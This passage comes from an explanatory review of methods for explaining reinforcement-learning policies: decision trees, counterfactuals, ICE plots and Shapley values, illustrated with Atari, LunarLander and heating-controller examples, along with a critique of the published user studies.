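Decision trees are also easier to understand when their features are readable. One of the MsPacman trees first splits on whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, but this feature is a number from inside a neural network and has no known meaning in the game. In LunarLander, the features are physical quantities, so a pilot could judge whether a tree's rules make sense. For example, the PPO agent's tree fires the main engine when the craft is descending faster than 0.1 and its angular velocity is at most 0.02.

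Named features also let researchers compare agents. In LunarLander, vertical velocity had the largest average Shapley value for all three algorithms. In the 2022 climate-policy study, by contrast, agents trained on the same task had very different SHAP values. The Atari agents can't be meaningfully compared this way because each agent's network learns its own 16 features, so feature 12 of one agent doesn't correspond to feature 12 of another.

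Decision trees should suit building controllers because the controllers' features usually have names and units. Distill2Explain (Gokhale et al., 2024), one of the methods in the ReShap paper's comparison, converts policies for simulated home energy management into a form of decision tree.

### Counterfactuals and the nearest switch

A *counterfactual* explanation gives a small change to the state that would have led to a different action. Suppose the on/off heater is running in an occupied room at 18 °C. It would have been off at 19 °C, or if the room had been empty. People often want this kind of explanation when they ask why the heating is on.

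An ICE curve contains the counterfactuals that change only one feature. The analyst measures the distance from the dot that marks the real state to the nearest point where the action switches, which is 1 degree in this example.

A counterfactual search can also change several features together. At 14 °C in an occupied room, the heater stays on if the room empties, because the threshold for an empty room is 15 °C. The ICE curve for occupancy is therefore flat in this state, and the curve for temperature switches only at 19 °C, 5 degrees away. Neither curve shows that the heater would be off if the room were empty and 1 degree warmer.

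To find the "smallest" change, the analyst has to decide how to compare changes in different features, such as whether emptying a room is a larger change than warming it by 5 degrees. This choice determines which explanation the search returns. The search may also return an unrealistic state, so the analyst should restrict it to changes that could happen.

The changed state can also be an image. Li and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which Olson and colleagues altered images of Atari games to see how the agent's choice changed. Counterfactuals can also change the action instead of the state. The ReShap paper cites a 2025 method by Dong, Zhang and Feng that shows how alternative actions change outcomes, which is closer to simulating a return than to plotting an ICE curve.

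### What user studies have tested

No published study appears to have tested whether people predict a policy's actions better with ICE or partial dependence plots. The user studies that accompany the SILVER extension and ReShap tested decision trees instead.

In the 2025 study, Qian and colleagues recruited 30 people with training in reinforcement learning. Participants saw a decision tree and the feature values of states from MsPacman, and had to work out which action the tree would choose. The researchers recorded their accuracy and response times. After four questions, participants rated their trust in the tree from 1 to 5. The ReShap study used the same design with 50 participants.

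In one of the questions printed in the ReShap paper, feature 12 is about 6,893, feature 4 is 765 and feature 2 is 6,188. The 2025 tree tests whether these features are at most 14,173, 2,305 and 6,695 respectively. All three are, so the tree chooses action 7. The newer tree splits on features 13, 7 and 11 instead, so the ReShap questions probably refer to the older tree.

Participants can answer this question correctly by comparing three pairs of numbers, without knowing anything about the game or the agent. The correct answer is the tree's action, which may differ from the original policy's. High accuracy would show that people can follow the tree, but not that they understand the neural network. Neither paper describes a control group that used another explanation or none, so the studies can't show that trees help more than ICE plots would.

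A more useful test would have people predict the original policy's actions in new states. One group would receive ICE plots, another a tree, another Shapley values, and a control group only examples of past actions. The new states should include some where features interact, such as when a car is reversing, because a method that hides interactions could still do well on ordinary states.

### Combining the methods

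No study described here tests combinations of these methods with ICE plots on a policy, but the examples suggest several that should work.

Shapley values can help an analyst choose which ICE plots to draw. For a policy with 40 features, the analyst could calculate Shapley values in a few hundred states and start with the features that have the largest average absolute values. For the steering policy, this would select both the heading error and the gear. ICE curves for the heading error, coloured by gear, would show the reversal that a single pair of Shapley values doesn't show.

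The analyst should also look at the largest individual scores, because a feature can matter greatly in only a few states. For example, the electricity price might affect the office controller only during shortages and so have a low average score. If a feature has high on-manifold scores but flat ICE curves in every sampled state, the policy probably ignores it and the scores come from its correlation with other features.

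An analyst can use a tree and an ICE plot to check each other by drawing the policy's ICE curves and the tree's on the same axes, starting from the same states. The tree's curves are always flat or stepped, so the plot will show any slope that the tree has simplified. If the curves differ near the dots, the tree needs another split. If they differ only far from the dots, the disagreement may be in states the agent never reaches.

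Counterfactuals work well as a starting point for an ICE plot. Suppose a search finds that the policy would switch the heater off at 19 °C. The ICE curve shows whether the heater stays off in warmer rooms or comes back on at 20 °C, which could be a fault in the policy. If the counterfactual changes two features, a heat map over both would show whether the action changes back.
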